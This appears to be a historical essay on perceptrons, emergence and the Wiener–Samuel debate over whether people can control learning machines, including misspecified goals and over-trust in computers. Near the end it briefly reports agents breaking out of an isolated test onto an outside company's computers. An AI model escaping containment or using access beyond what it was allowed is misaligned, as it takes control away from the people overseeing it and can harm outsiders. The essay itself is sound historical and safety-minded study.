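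This argument is persuasive against anyone who plans to copy a brain connection by connection. It is weaker against self-organising systems, because a perceptron's builder doesn't need a wiring diagram. He can wire the association units at random, let training set the weights, and end up with a working machine without knowing in detail why it works. Believers in a critical size would deny Samuel's assumption that ability and understanding must grow together.

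Still, the perceptron experiments give Samuel some support, because they suggest that how the parts are connected matters a good deal. In one set of simulations, small perceptrons with twenty association units learned to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. With fixed wiring, networks with 50 connections to each association unit did worse than networks with only 4. The heavily connected networks did better than the others once training could change those connections as well. Extra connections evidently did not help by themselves, although the curves are averages over only ten networks, so the result is only suggestive.

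### What simple perceptrons cannot compute

Minsky and Papert set out their 1969 results on the limits of simple perceptrons in a book, *Perceptrons*. The standard small example uses two lamps. The network should answer +1 if exactly one lamp is lit, and −1 if neither or both are. Suppose each association unit sees only one lamp, and let a and b be the weights that count when the first and second lamps are lit. Let c be a constant that always counts. The four cases require:

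- neither lamp: c < 0
- first lamp only: a + c > 0
- second lamp only: b + c > 0
- both lamps: a + b + c < 0

Adding the second and third lines gives a + b + 2c > 0, so a + b + c must be greater than −c. Since c is negative, −c is positive, so a + b + c is also positive. That contradicts the fourth line, so no weights satisfy all four. The network can do the task if it has one more association unit that switches on only when both lamps are lit. With a = b = 2, c = −1 and a weight of −4 for the new unit, all four answers are correct.

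Minsky and Papert proved much more general results of this kind. To tell whether the number of lit points on a retina is odd or even, at least one association unit must be connected to every point. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece, some unit must have a number of connections that grows without limit as the retina grows. So if each unit has only, say, ten connections, no number of units can do either task on a large enough retina.

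That refutes the claim that enough connected parts will think however they are arranged, assuming that a thinking machine should be able to see whether a shape is in one piece. This kind of network does not gain that ability at any critical number of units.

Rosenblatt had proved in 1962 that for any retina of points that are either on or off, some three-layer perceptron can learn every possible way of sorting the pictures into two classes. This sounds like the opposite result, but the two are consistent because his proof connects each association unit to the whole retina and uses one unit for every possible picture. A 400-point retina, like the one on his own machine, would need about 10<sup>120</sup> units. Rosenblatt called the solution uneconomical and of little practical interest.

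A machine like that would also be a poor candidate for a mind, because it learns everything by rote. Rosenblatt pointed out that a three-layer perceptron trained on circles and triangles in the upper half of its retina cannot tell them apart in the lower half. To play checkers, it would have to learn the right reply to every possible position.

His most telling example was adding up a million digits. A three-layer perceptron would need to represent all 10<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible sequences of a million digits. A machine that could process one digit at a time and keep a running total would need only about 100 million states. In this case, no builder could hope to add enough parts to make up for poor organisation.

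None of this rules out the more modest idea that a well-organised machine needs a certain size before it can think. The 1969 theorems apply to networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending perceptrons to more layers would be sterile, but they offered this as a judgement for others to test. Rosenblatt had already tried adjusting the inner connections too, using partly random corrections, and listed finding an efficient method among the problems still to solve.

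The decline of such networks seems to have begun before *Perceptrons* came out, so the book was probably not the only reason researchers turned to symbolic AI. Citation counts that Haigh reports in *Communications of the ACM* show that work on networks was more prominent than symbolic AI through the 1950s and into the early 1960s.

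## What researchers of the 1980s meant by emergence

Rosenblatt used the word "emergence" about his perceptrons in 1962. By the late 1980s it was common in AI, but people did not always mean the same thing by it. The difference matters when asking whether a machine could start thinking by accident. In one sense of "emergent", nobody could have predicted that the machine would think, however much they knew about its parts, while in another sense a builder with enough knowledge and patience might have.

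### Two senses of the word

The English writer George Henry Lewes introduced "emergent" as a philosophical term in the 1870s, contrasting it with "resultant". If two people push a cart in the same direction, the combined force is a resultant because it is the sum of their pushes. An emergent effect differs in kind from its causes and is not their sum.

The Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad made the idea stricter in 1925. For him, a property of a whole is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts taken separately or in other combinations. He thought that someone who knew everything about hydrogen and oxygen, but had never come across water, would have to examine some to learn its properties. Broad took his best examples from chemistry, and they looked doubtful within a few years, when physicists began to explain chemical bonds by the behaviour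 of electrons.

In the weaker sense, a system's behaviour is emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules, but the derivation is so long or complicated that people usually have to run the system and watch. A whirlpool is emergent in this sense. Its water molecules follow their ordinary laws, but nobody would guess from reading those laws that whirlpools form.

If thought were emergent in Broad's sense, a builder could not learn from any study of a machine's components whether the finished machine would think. If thought is emergent only in the weaker sense, the builder can at least make small versions and measure them. He may still be unpleasantly surprised, because a calculation that is possible in theory may be impractical to carry out.

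### The return of neural networks

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences devoted the winter 1988 issue of its journal, *Daedalus*, to artificial intelligence. In it, Seymour Papert, who had written *Perceptrons* with Minsky, recalled attending a planning meeting for the issue in late 1985. He would not have believed then that connectionism was about to become the main topic wherever people discussed AI. Connectionists try to produce intelligence by training the connections between simple units in a network instead of writing rules. The connectionist handbook, *Parallel Distributed Processing*, sold six thousand copies on its first day, according to an essay in the same issue by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer.

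The sociologist Sherry Turkle gave the movement a broader name, "emergent AI". She wrote that in the older kind of AI, a researcher questions an expert and turns the answers into rules, whereas in emergent AI, a rule is a pattern that an observer infers from what the machine does. She compared the perceptron to a weighted vote among a thousand simple-minded meteorologists. The vote can produce a forecast of rain even though none of the voters has a concept of rain. If a few of them go mad, the forecasts get only slightly worse.

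The forecast is emergent only in the weak sense, because anyone with the weights and the votes can work it out. But Turkle describes the typical emergent-AI researcher as staying up all night watching a computer's lights twinkle, hoping that the interactions inside will create intelligence. People who feared giant brains had imagined much the same scene.

Papert thought the hopes went far beyond the evidence. His example was a small network in the handbook, which he nicknamed Exor. It had learned to tell whether two inputs, each a one or a zero, were different, which is the same problem as the two lamps. This took 2,232 training trials, or 558 for each of the four possible cases if they came up equally often. Papert thought one could be impressed that Exor learned at all or unimpressed that it learned so slowly. A network can learn to answer yes to one-zero, or to zero-one, much more easily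 than it can learn to do both. He and Minsky had proved that for some combined tasks this added difficulty can grow without limit.

He suspected that connectionism might therefore have a weak foundation. It had succeeded only on toy problems, and nobody had shown that its methods would work on problems of a realistic size. He also doubted that better hardware had caused the revival, since the famous demonstrations all ran on small computers and could have been done in 1970.

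Papert also argued that showing that a few simulated neurons can learn something does not explain how a person walks and thinks at the same time, just as an account of how life began in a primeval soup does not explain why tigers have stripes. This is a good argument against using "emergence" as an answer. Someone who asks how a network came to do arithmetic and is told that the ability emerged learns only that no single unit does it.

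### What a trained network has learned

The Dreyfus brothers were less critical of connectionism than of symbolic AI. They thought symbolic AI had failed because it assumed that every part of life has a theory that programmers can write down. Networks do not need that assumption. But the brothers saw a problem with networks that is important for understanding machines that behave in ways nobody intended.

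A useful network has to generalise, which means giving the right answer for new inputs of the same type as its training examples. Suppose a builder trains a network to recognise cups, and all the cups in his pictures happen to be white. If it then rejects a blue cup, he will say that it has failed to generalise. The Dreyfuses pointed out that one could equally well say the network had been using a different definition of "the same type" all along, and the blue cup revealed the difference.

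A designer can reduce the risk by building the network so that it can generalise only in ways he has approved beforehand. The network then has only the intelligence he gave it for that setting, and lacks the common sense to adapt to others. The brothers suspected that a machine would share people's sense of what is reasonable only if it also shared their needs, emotions and vulnerable bodies. They concluded that human-like intelligence was a very long way off. They did not discuss danger here, though a capable machine could clearly be dangerous if it learned a different definition from the one its builders intended, without their noticing.

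Looking inside a network did not settle what it had learned either. Geoffrey Hinton had trained one on family relationships, and some of its inner units corresponded roughly to features people use, such as generation or nationality, but most corresponded to nothing anyone had a word for. The Dreyfuses added that teaching such a network one more fact could change what some of its units stood for.

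### Hillis on critical mass

The fullest treatment of emergence in the issue was Daniel Hillis's *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden* (1988). Hillis had designed the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 small processors working at once. He began with snowflakes and whirlpools, whose shapes follow in a far from obvious way from simple rules for how water molecules interact. He wrote that it would be very convenient if intelligence came from randomly connected neurons in the same way. A builder could then keep adding artificial neurons until the network reached "some critical mass", when it "would spontaneously begin to think".

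He called this a seductive idea because it would let people build intelligence without first understanding it, and understanding it was probably a long way off. He thought it also appealed to people who dislike mechanical explanations of the mind. For them, he wrote, ignorance of how emergence works is "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul", since they can accept that thought has physical causes and still believe that nobody will ever trace it back to those causes.

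Hillis rejected the idea as a plan for building anything, because the concept of emergence does not tell a builder how to connect the neurons or explain why the result would work. He did not claim to have shown that a large random network could never think, so his objection does not rule out a machine that comes to think by accident. But such an accident would be likely only if a fair share of the ways of connecting a large number of parts produced thought, and neither he nor anyone else in the debate offered a reason to believe that. David Waltz, a computer scientist writing in the same issue of Daedalus, thought it very unlikely that a big, randomly connected system could learn the organisation of a whole mind from scratch. He observed that horses can walk and avoid obstacles within minutes of birth, so at least some animals start with a good deal of organisation.

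### The songs and the apes

Hillis used a parable instead of critical mass. In it, a race of upright apes living about two and a half million years ago liked to imitate one another's sounds. They repeated the catchier sequences of sounds, or "songs", more often. Songs sometimes died out and sometimes combined, and so they evolved. They competed for apes to sing them, and a song succeeded by being repeated, whether or not it benefited the apes.

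At first the songs were parasites. Then some became attached to particular moods or activities, and an ape who listened carefully could tell that another had found food or was about to attack. Apes with a better memory for songs now had an advantage, and more apes remembered the useful songs, so the apes and the songs improved each other. Eventually the songs became knowledge, customs and ways of thinking, and the apes became people, with larger brains and a longer childhood in which to learn.

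He asked readers to take this as a story and not as a theory, but he used it to make a point about what intelligence consists of. On this view a brain, or an artificial network, is only the equivalent of the ape in the story. It supports thinking much as the chemistry of a cell supports genes. He borrowed the comparison from the physicist Freeman Dyson, who had suggested that life began when parasitic DNA infected droplets that were already growing and dividing. However large an artificial network became, it would do little thinking without human knowledge, the equivalent of the songs. A builder would have to "inoculate" it with that knowledge, in a process something like bringing up a child.

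In a skeptical essay for Daedalus, the philosopher Hilary Putnam explained why intelligence might not emerge easily from a general method of learning. As far as anyone knew, he wrote, no speaker of Inuit had ever entered Emerson Hall at Harvard. A machine that learns only by projecting regularities into the future might conclude that an Inuit speaker would lose his language on walking through the door. A child knows better, but it's hard to say whether the child learned this or was born inclined to believe it. Putnam suspected that evolution had produced human intelligence through billions of small bits of tinkering, with no master program behind them. If so, there might be no short way to reproduce it. He allowed that a general method of learning might exist, but he saw no one with an interesting idea of how it would work.

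Hillis and Putnam both deny that size alone would make a machine think, but they disagree about how much else it needs. Hillis hopes that a fairly simple substrate plus an education will be enough, while Putnam suspects that the substrate is itself a huge collection of special abilities.

### How large would the machine have to be?

Hillis thought a builder needs to know the right size, and he tried to work it out. He asked how many bits of information a typical person has learned, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

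Experiments on memorising random syllables suggested that people can store at most about one "chunk" a second, and he put a chunk at less than 100 bits. A twenty-year-old who had learned at that speed for sixteen hours a day, and forgotten nothing, would have been learning for about 420 million seconds:

20 × 365 × 16 × 3,600 ≈ 4.2 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds

At 100 bits a second this comes to 42 billion bits, which he rounded up to a ceiling of 50 billion. But he knew of no evidence that anyone, even people famous for their feats of recall, can commit more than a few bits a second to long-term memory. At 2.4 bits a second the total is almost exactly 10<sup>9</sup>. He finally estimated that an intelligent machine would need 10<sup>9</sup> bits, give or take two orders of magnitude, or about 1 megabyte to 12 gigabytes. The figure encouraged him as a builder, but as a human being he did not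 like to think that his lifetime of memories would fit on a reel of magnetic tape.

In 1950 Turing had given the same number as the most that he expected such a machine to need, though the agreement doesn't prove much because estimates ranged so widely. Waltz, using another contributor's count of the brain's connections, put its memory at 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bytes, over 300 million times as much as Hillis did. Waltz was estimating the brain's total capacity, while Hillis was estimating only what a person has learned, stored as compactly as possible. Hillis assumed a limit of 100 bits a second, but the eyes send the brain more than a million times as much information as that. He admitted that his estimate would be much too low if people stored images directly, but he knew of no evidence that they do.

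If the machine stored its knowledge at a tenth of the ideal efficiency, 10<sup>9</sup> bits of knowledge would take up 10<sup>10</sup> bits of memory. Hillis guessed that it would have to consult much of this memory several times a second, or about 10<sup>11</sup> bits a second. An ordinary computer of the time could handle at most 10<sup>8</sup> bits a second, while the Connection Machine could handle about 10<sup>11</sup>. Waltz gives the Connection Machine's largest memory as 2 gigabytes, or 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits.

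By these estimates, a big enough machine already existed in 1988, and it did not think. The estimates may have been too low, but if they were roughly right, the machine lacked something other than size, as the parable would suggest. Waltz drew a similar lesson from his larger figures. He calculated that falling prices would put a computer with the brain's memory and processing power within reach of a $20 million budget by about 2017, but he thought the hardware might well be the easiest part.

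### Building without understanding

Arthur Samuel had expected that the power to make thinking machines and the power to control them would grow together, because both depend on understanding thought. An experiment by Hillis is evidence against this.

Hillis had set up a simulation in which programs for sorting numbers evolved. Each program was a pattern of comparisons and exchanges. The faster and more accurately it sorted, the better its chance of surviving to produce offspring, which combined the instructions of two parents with an occasional random change. After tens of thousands of generations, a population of hundreds of thousands of programs had evolved to sort very efficiently. Although Hillis had written the simulation, he did not understand in detail how the programs worked or how they had come about. If the simulation had failed, he would have had very little idea how to fix it.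 He expected people to understand just as little about an emergent intelligence produced in a similar way.

So a person can produce a working program without understanding how it works. Hillis still had some control, because he decided what counted as good sorting, and anyone can check whether a list of numbers is in order. Good judgement in a mind is much harder to define or check for, and a program that evolved to score well on a poor test might do something very different from what its builder wanted.

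In his other example, physicists simulated flowing liquids with imaginary particles that all move at one speed along a six-sided grid and bounce off each other. Real molecules don't move this way, but the particles keep their number and energy constant, as real ones do, and that was enough to produce realistic whirlpools and turbulence. The physicists could do this without knowing every detail of water, but they had to know which details they could leave out, and nobody knew that about thought.

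### Artificial life

The word "emergence" was just as popular among people who wanted to create life. In September 1987 Christopher Langton brought about 160 computer scientists, biologists and others to Los Alamos for the first workshop on artificial life. Langton held that life depends on how material is organised, whatever the material, and that a computer could therefore have it. He thought the way to get lifelike behaviour was to give simple rules to many small parts, with no rules for the whole.

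Craig Reynolds showed a film of simulated birds, which he called "boids". Each followed a few instructions, such as avoiding obstacles and staying near its neighbours without hitting them. Nobody had planned the flock's movements. In one scene the flock split to pass a pillar, and a boid flew into the pillar, fluttered for a moment and struggled on behind the others. Peter Broadwell described his simulated aquarium, where fish ate fish of another colour, grew, mated and died. The population usually settled at half a dozen adults. One night some visitors at a computer graphics show changed the settings and left the simulation running. In the morning he found sixty tiny fish of a single species circling in a school, which he had never designed them to do.

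Langton said that nobody can predict the outcome of such interactions even in principle. His claim differs from Broad's because the rules are simple and completely known, and anyone can explain afterwards, step by step, how the school of fish formed. But nobody has a reliable short cut that gives the outcome without running the steps. Anyone who wants to know what such a system will do therefore has to let it run, which is harmless in a simulated aquarium but could have serious consequences elsewhere.

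### Who connected emergence with danger?

Langton came closest to fearing a takeover, though he did not predict that artificial life would take charge of human affairs. He pointed out that people had gained the power to extinguish life by the middle of the century and would be able to create it by the end, and he found it hard to say which was the heavier responsibility. He worried that no one could foresee all the effects of altering living things or making new ones. He was just as concerned for the creatures, and asked what right people would have to make something alive inside a computer and then switch it off.

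Hillis hoped that human thought would live on without flesh and bones, though he called this a dream, driven more by hope than by the likelihood of success. He remarked that an artificial mind, like a child, would be open to bad ideas as well as good ones, but he did not develop the point. The threat Turkle described was to people's idea of themselves, because if a mind is a crowd of simple agents with nobody in charge, it is hard to say where the self is.

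Waltz was the most practical of them. He expected intelligent machines to seem alien and to have no recognisable human emotions unless someone deliberately added them. They would also lack drives like hunger and the urge to reproduce, which evolution had given to animals. This is a reason to doubt that a machine would seek power for its own sake, though it could still do harm while pursuing an assigned goal. He thought such machines were likely enough that policy planning should start at once. He worried about what people would choose to do with them, and in a note on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people, he added that the first highly intelligent mobile robots would probably be inside tanks and fighter aircraft.

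These writers described networks that generalise in unintended ways and programs that work for reasons their author cannot follow. These observations were most of what they needed to argue that emergence is dangerous, but none of them used them to warn of a takeover. Vinge did include large computer networks that might "wake up" among his routes to superhuman intelligence, but he wrote in 1993 and not as a connectionist.

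### Sudden abilities in language models

In 1988, Papert questioned whether neural networks could work at a very large size, and Putnam could not see how a fairly general method could pick up natural language. Large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable weights that learn chiefly by predicting the next piece of a text, have since shown that both are possible. They don't support the theory of critical mass, because a network of the same size produces gibberish before training. They fit Hillis's idea of inoculating an artificial mind with human knowledge much better.

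In 2022 AI researchers began to use "emergent" for abilities that small language models lack and larger ones have, particularly when test scores stay near zero through several increases in model size and then rise sharply. The word soon came back into dispute, as critics replied that many of these jumps result from how the tests are scored.

Suppose a test asks for sums with ten-digit answers and gives a mark only if all ten digits are right. If a model has probability p of getting any one digit right, and its errors are independent, its chance of a mark is p<sup>10</sup>.

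| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If larger models get steadily better at single digits, their scores on whole sums will stay close to zero for a long time and then climb steeply, even though nothing inside them has changed abruptly. A short test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of getting each sum right will score exactly zero on a hundred sums about nine times in ten, and so appear to have no ability at all. The jump looks sharper still if researchers test only a few models, each ten times the size of the last, because they have no results for the sizes in between.

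The jump still matters, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong, and people who rely on the answers need the whole sum to be right. A steady curve also doesn't help much with forecasting if researchers find it only afterwards, once they know which ability to break down and how. A developer who had watched only the marks for whole sums would still have been just as surprised, even though a better measure existed.

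A smooth curve also does not prove that a model changed gradually. If a model learns hundreds of small skills, each suddenly but at different times, its average score will rise smoothly. The shape of a curve therefore cannot show whether a system has changed abruptly. Researchers have to examine the network itself as it grows or learns to see whether it has begun to do the task in a different way.

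## Machines that learn, and people who defer to them

Hillis could not explain in detail how his evolved sorting programs worked. Nearly thirty years earlier, Norbert Wiener had argued that this kind of ignorance could be disastrous. Wiener was a mathematician at MIT and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He lectured on the subject to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago in December 1959, and the association's journal, *Science*, printed a version the following May. That paper, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), took much of its evidence from the checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. Samuel replied in *Science* that September. The two men agreed almost entirely about what the program did but disagreed about its implications.

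### How the checkers program learned

Samuel worked on his checkers program in his spare time. He had a version running in 1952 and one that could learn in 1955, and television viewers saw the program in February 1956. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel explained how it chose its moves.

The program looked ahead, usually at least three moves and further if a capture was pending. It scored each position it reached with a weighted sum of features such as the difference in pieces and the freedom to move. Then it worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the machine. Samuel drew a simplified tree with sixteen final positions, in which the machine has four possible moves, the opponent has two replies to each, and the machine then has two moves to choose from.

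| Machine's move | Scores available after one reply | Scores available after the other reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +100 or +50 | +20 or −7 | +20 |
| B | +4 or −3 | 0 or +3 | +3 |
| C | −10 or −20 | −70 or −100 | −70 |
| D | +3 or +7 | +15 or −5 | +7 |

Move A could lead to a score of 100, but only if the opponent helped. A sensible opponent will make the other reply, which limits the machine to 20. That is still the best of the four values, so the machine plays A.

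The simpler of Samuel's two learning methods was to store positions with their scores. When the program looked three moves ahead and reached a position stored in an earlier game, the stored score already took account of three more moves, so the program in effect searched six moves ahead. Its tape came to hold about 53,000 positions, and the program discarded those that seldom came up. It learned to play very good openings and to recognise most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game hardly improved. Samuel estimated that improving it would take at least twenty times as many positions.

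His other method changed the weights. He supplied a list of 38 features, of which the program used 16 at a time, and the program worked out how much each should count and whether it was good or bad. After each move, it compared the score it had given the earlier position with the score it now got by looking ahead. If the earlier score was +5 and the new one +20, the earlier score had been too low, so the program gave more weight to features that had raised it and less to those that had lowered it. A feature that repeatedly ranked as the least useful went back to the reserve list, and another took its place.

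This method was circular, because the program was checking its scores against other scores of its own. Samuel noted in a footnote that it could make them agree perfectly by counting the squares on the board, which never change. To prevent this, he made the advantage in pieces a fixed part of the score that the program could not alter. He also remarked that if he reversed the sign of that term, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and would get better at it by learning.

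In one 28-game test, a copy of the program that learned as it played faced a copy whose weights stayed fixed during each game. The program played extremely poorly at first, but by the end people were calling it a better-than-average player, although it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one. At least twenty different features had the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. From this and a second, steadier series of games, Samuel concluded that a computer could learn in eight or ten hours to play better than the person who had programmed it.

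Samuel's checkers program was still not a great player. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* uses Chinook, a much stronger program from the 1990s, to re-examine the earlier program's celebrated win over a player named Nealey. Shortly before the end, Samuel's program made a blunder that gave Nealey a chance to draw, which he missed.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener was attacking a belief much like Lovelace's, that the Analytical Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In the popular version that he met, nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. He thought people took this to mean that a man-made machine must always remain open to human interference, and that they had dismissed Butler's predictions on the strength of it. (Lovelace's objection is still in use. The American Scholar's *No Ghost in the Machine* borrows her words as the heading for an argument that computers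 cannot think.)

Wiener first argued that learning machines could show originality. Samuel had chosen the features for his checkers program, but the program found its own weights for them, and people who played it reported tactics that nobody had foreseen. Because it could also beat its programmer, Wiener concluded that such machines escape from the "completely effective control" of their makers. The word "completely" matters here because Samuel still had some control and could restore an earlier set of weights.

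Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But if the machine works much faster than they do, they may not understand what it did until long after it has finished. A driver with good brakes will still hit a wall if he sees it too late. People also need information to intervene, because someone with his hand on the off switch is helpless if he cannot tell when to use it. Wiener pointed out that patients with locomotor ataxia may likewise have sound muscles and yet be unable to stand, because they receive no information about the position of their limbs.

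Finally, a machine pursues the goal it has been given, which may differ from the goal its owner had in mind. Wiener's best-known illustration is the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water while his master is away and cannot stop it. The sorcerer returns just in time to save him from drowning. Wiener added that the boy might have drowned if he had had to search his master's books for the right spell. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. His son is then killed by factory machinery, and the son's employer brings the father exactly that sum as consolation.

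Wiener also gave the example of an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output and goes bankrupt because he finds out six months too late that he cannot sell the bottles. The owner stated the wrong goal and failed to check the result, which can be ruinous even if the machine does not learn or work especially fast. The three steps are therefore separate dangers, and the worst case is a machine that combines them.

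Wiener thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to push the nuclear button. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to teach it anything would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

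Suppose that a game awards one point for each enemy missile site destroyed, subtracts one for each site lost, and ignores cities. A policy earns ten points if it destroys forty sites and loses thirty, whether or not anyone in either country survives. More practice would help the machine earn more points, but it would not make the score a better measure of success. Samuel's remark about give-away checkers describes the same problem in a harmless setting.

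Wiener concluded that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener went further when he compared machines to slaves. He wrote that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. A clever Greek philosopher owned by a duller Roman, for example, must often have directed his master instead of obeying him. Wiener thought that as machines became more capable, they came closer to the dominance Butler had foreseen.

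### Samuel's reply

Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of Samuel's answer. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", doesn't work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, only what someone has put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by the programmer's rules. It can do nothing until someone has told it how to proceed.

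Four years later, Burck reported that Samuel said much the same. Samuel expected programs to one day modify their own rules, write programs for other machines and even design more powerful computers, but only after people had shown them how.

This is a good answer to the comparison with slavery. The Greek philosopher can dominate his master because he has wishes of his own to put first, whereas the checkers program had no wishes. It played to gain pieces because Samuel had fixed that term in its scoring formula, and it would have played just as hard to lose them if he had changed the term's sign.

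But the rest of Wiener's argument doesn't require machines to have a will. The enchanted broom in the fable and the bottle factory both cause harm because they do what someone told them to do.

Samuel seems not to have noticed how much he conceded with his phrase about subsidiary intentions. When the checkers program gives up one piece now to take two later, it derives that sacrifice from a goal Samuel chose, but he did not choose the sacrifice itself. This is harmless in checkers, but in the war game a machine might derive the sacrifice of a city in the same way, and the inhabitants would not be reassured that the intention came indirectly from a programmer.

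People can disagree about whether "intention" is the right word. John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth project, argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976) that it can be legitimate to speak of a machine's beliefs, intentions and wants if doing so helps people describe its state or predict what it will do. On this view, one can say that the checkers program wants to win pieces without believing that there is a separate mind inside it.

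Samuel concluded that anyone who disagreed with him must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people's actions are as mechanical as a machine's. Some of his colleagues would have readily accepted the second view. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon told Burck that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer. Wiener could accept everything Samuel said about the will and still worry about the bottles.

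### Following a program and being predictable

Samuel was answering the charge that machines have purposes of their own, but Wiener's main concern was that their makers cannot tell in time what they will do. Pointing out that a machine follows its program would answer this concern only if writing a program meant knowing everything it would lead the machine to do.

Turing had already made this point in his reply to Lovelace. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that anyone who learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Someone who accepts Euclid's axioms has in a sense accepted every theorem, but still has to find the theorems, and some may be surprising.

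Samuel's checkers program followed its instructions throughout, but he had to run it to find out what they would produce. He wrote the learning procedure because he did not know what the weights should be, and he could not have said in advance which features would rank highest. He admitted that he had tried and failed to define some of the ideas expert players seem to use, and that he had come upon some of his features more or less by accident.

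In a 1952 article for the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked, "Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay Its Designer?" If the designer has to specify every good move himself, the machine can have no more skill than he has. Ashby answered that the designer can instead let the machine try variations at random and keep those that succeed. Natural selection produced the human brain in this way, without a cleverer designer. Samuel's program later outplayed him at checkers, although it relied much more on experience of the game than on chance.

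Burck quotes Samuel as believing that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than being intelligent oneself. Samuel's own work suggests this is true only in a limited sense. He had to understand how a program could improve its play, but he didn't have to understand checkers as well as the program eventually played it. His conclusion that people "will necessarily be on top" therefore doesn't follow.

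Unpredictable moves are not always dangerous. Samuel could not say which move his checkers program would make next, but he knew it would be legal, would tend to win pieces and would affect nothing off the board. A weak chess player can't predict a champion's moves either, but can still predict who will win. The danger depends on whether people can still be sure of the things they care about. In checkers they can, because the rules limit what the machine can do. Nobody can list every possible action in a war or a market, so we can infer little from success at checkers about how a learning machine would behave there.

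Wiener's evidence was weaker than his conclusion, because a program that could win a board game showed that unforeseen strategies were possible, but not that they would be harmful. Still, Samuel's general claim has become less convincing, since METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had broken into an outside company's computers during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated.

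Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on Wiener's work, written for a colleague in Pittsburgh, Samuel (1981) said that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. He preferred a 1952 paper in which Wiener had said that machines were dangerous only as an embodiment of human stupidity, not because they had a will of their own. Samuel thought this was still true, and that Wiener's followers did science a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

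Samuel worked for IBM, the largest maker of computers, which had an interest in calming the public. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a 1960 newspaper page on which IBM's experts promise that electronic brains will not take over the world. But Samuel kept defending the same view in old age and in private letters, so he very probably believed it.

A few weeks before Wiener's article came out, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a way for people to use fast machines and stay in charge. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), he imagined a close partnership in which people would set the goals, decide the criteria and evaluate the results. Such a partnership would have saved the owner of the bottle factory if he had kept checking his stock.

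### Why people might stop deciding

Wiener came to think that people might stop watching the machines. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview U.S. News & World Report published in February 1964, about a month before he died, he described the danger as "essentially intellectual laziness". He complained of people who worshipped gadgets and wanted to leave everything to "Tin Mike". If people let machines become smarter than themselves, he said, the result would be suicide, not assassination.

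When the interviewer asked whether people were using computers intelligently, Wiener said they were in ten per cent of cases, and that in many of the others they were using the machine "to buy intelligence that isn't there". He gave no basis for the figure, which is best read as an expression of annoyance. He returned to the war games and called it "top-level foolishness" to program them with artificial measures of success. He wanted a machine that would tell people what would happen if they pushed the button in many different circumstances, and when not to push it, rather than one that would tell them when to push it.

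By now Wiener's position was much closer to Samuel's than their exchange in *Science* suggests, because he too was blaming people. They still differed about how worried to be. Samuel treated human failings as a reason not to blame the computer, whereas Wiener thought computers made those failings far more dangerous.

David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, the Seattle engineer and psychologist whose worry about military computers Burck reported, had tried to explain the habit in November 1962. History of Information's *The Man-Computer Relationship* reprints the opening and conclusions of their article in *Science*, which begins with Wiener's war game. They thought wider use of computers was inevitable and necessary, but were struck by how much some people expected to hand over to them. The president of an association of machine accountants had recently said that machines would soon make 80 to 90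 per cent of the executive decisions in American industry.

In their account, computers do routine work so well that people begin to give them problems for which nobody can say exactly what a good answer would be. People feel least sure of their own judgement on these problems and would like a neat solution. The computer supplies one that covers part of the problem. Because it comes with "an aura of respectability" and there is often little time to think about it, people are tempted to accept it without question.

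Johnson and Kobler give the example, which Burck retells, of choosing a route for a new highway. A computer can work out the best line from physical measurements, but the calculation may leave out whether the road will make the place ugly, and a reader could not tell this from the printed answer. Johnson and Kobler also thought that many people were glad to escape from responsibility, and that a computer made this easier because it never hesitates or becomes emotionally involved. They believed that even scientists who knew the machine's limits might trust it too widely after finding it so useful on narrow problems.

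In this account, the officials who approve the highway could reject the route at any time, but if they never do, their approval makes little practical difference. No machine seizes power the way the computer does in the 1970 film *Colossus*.

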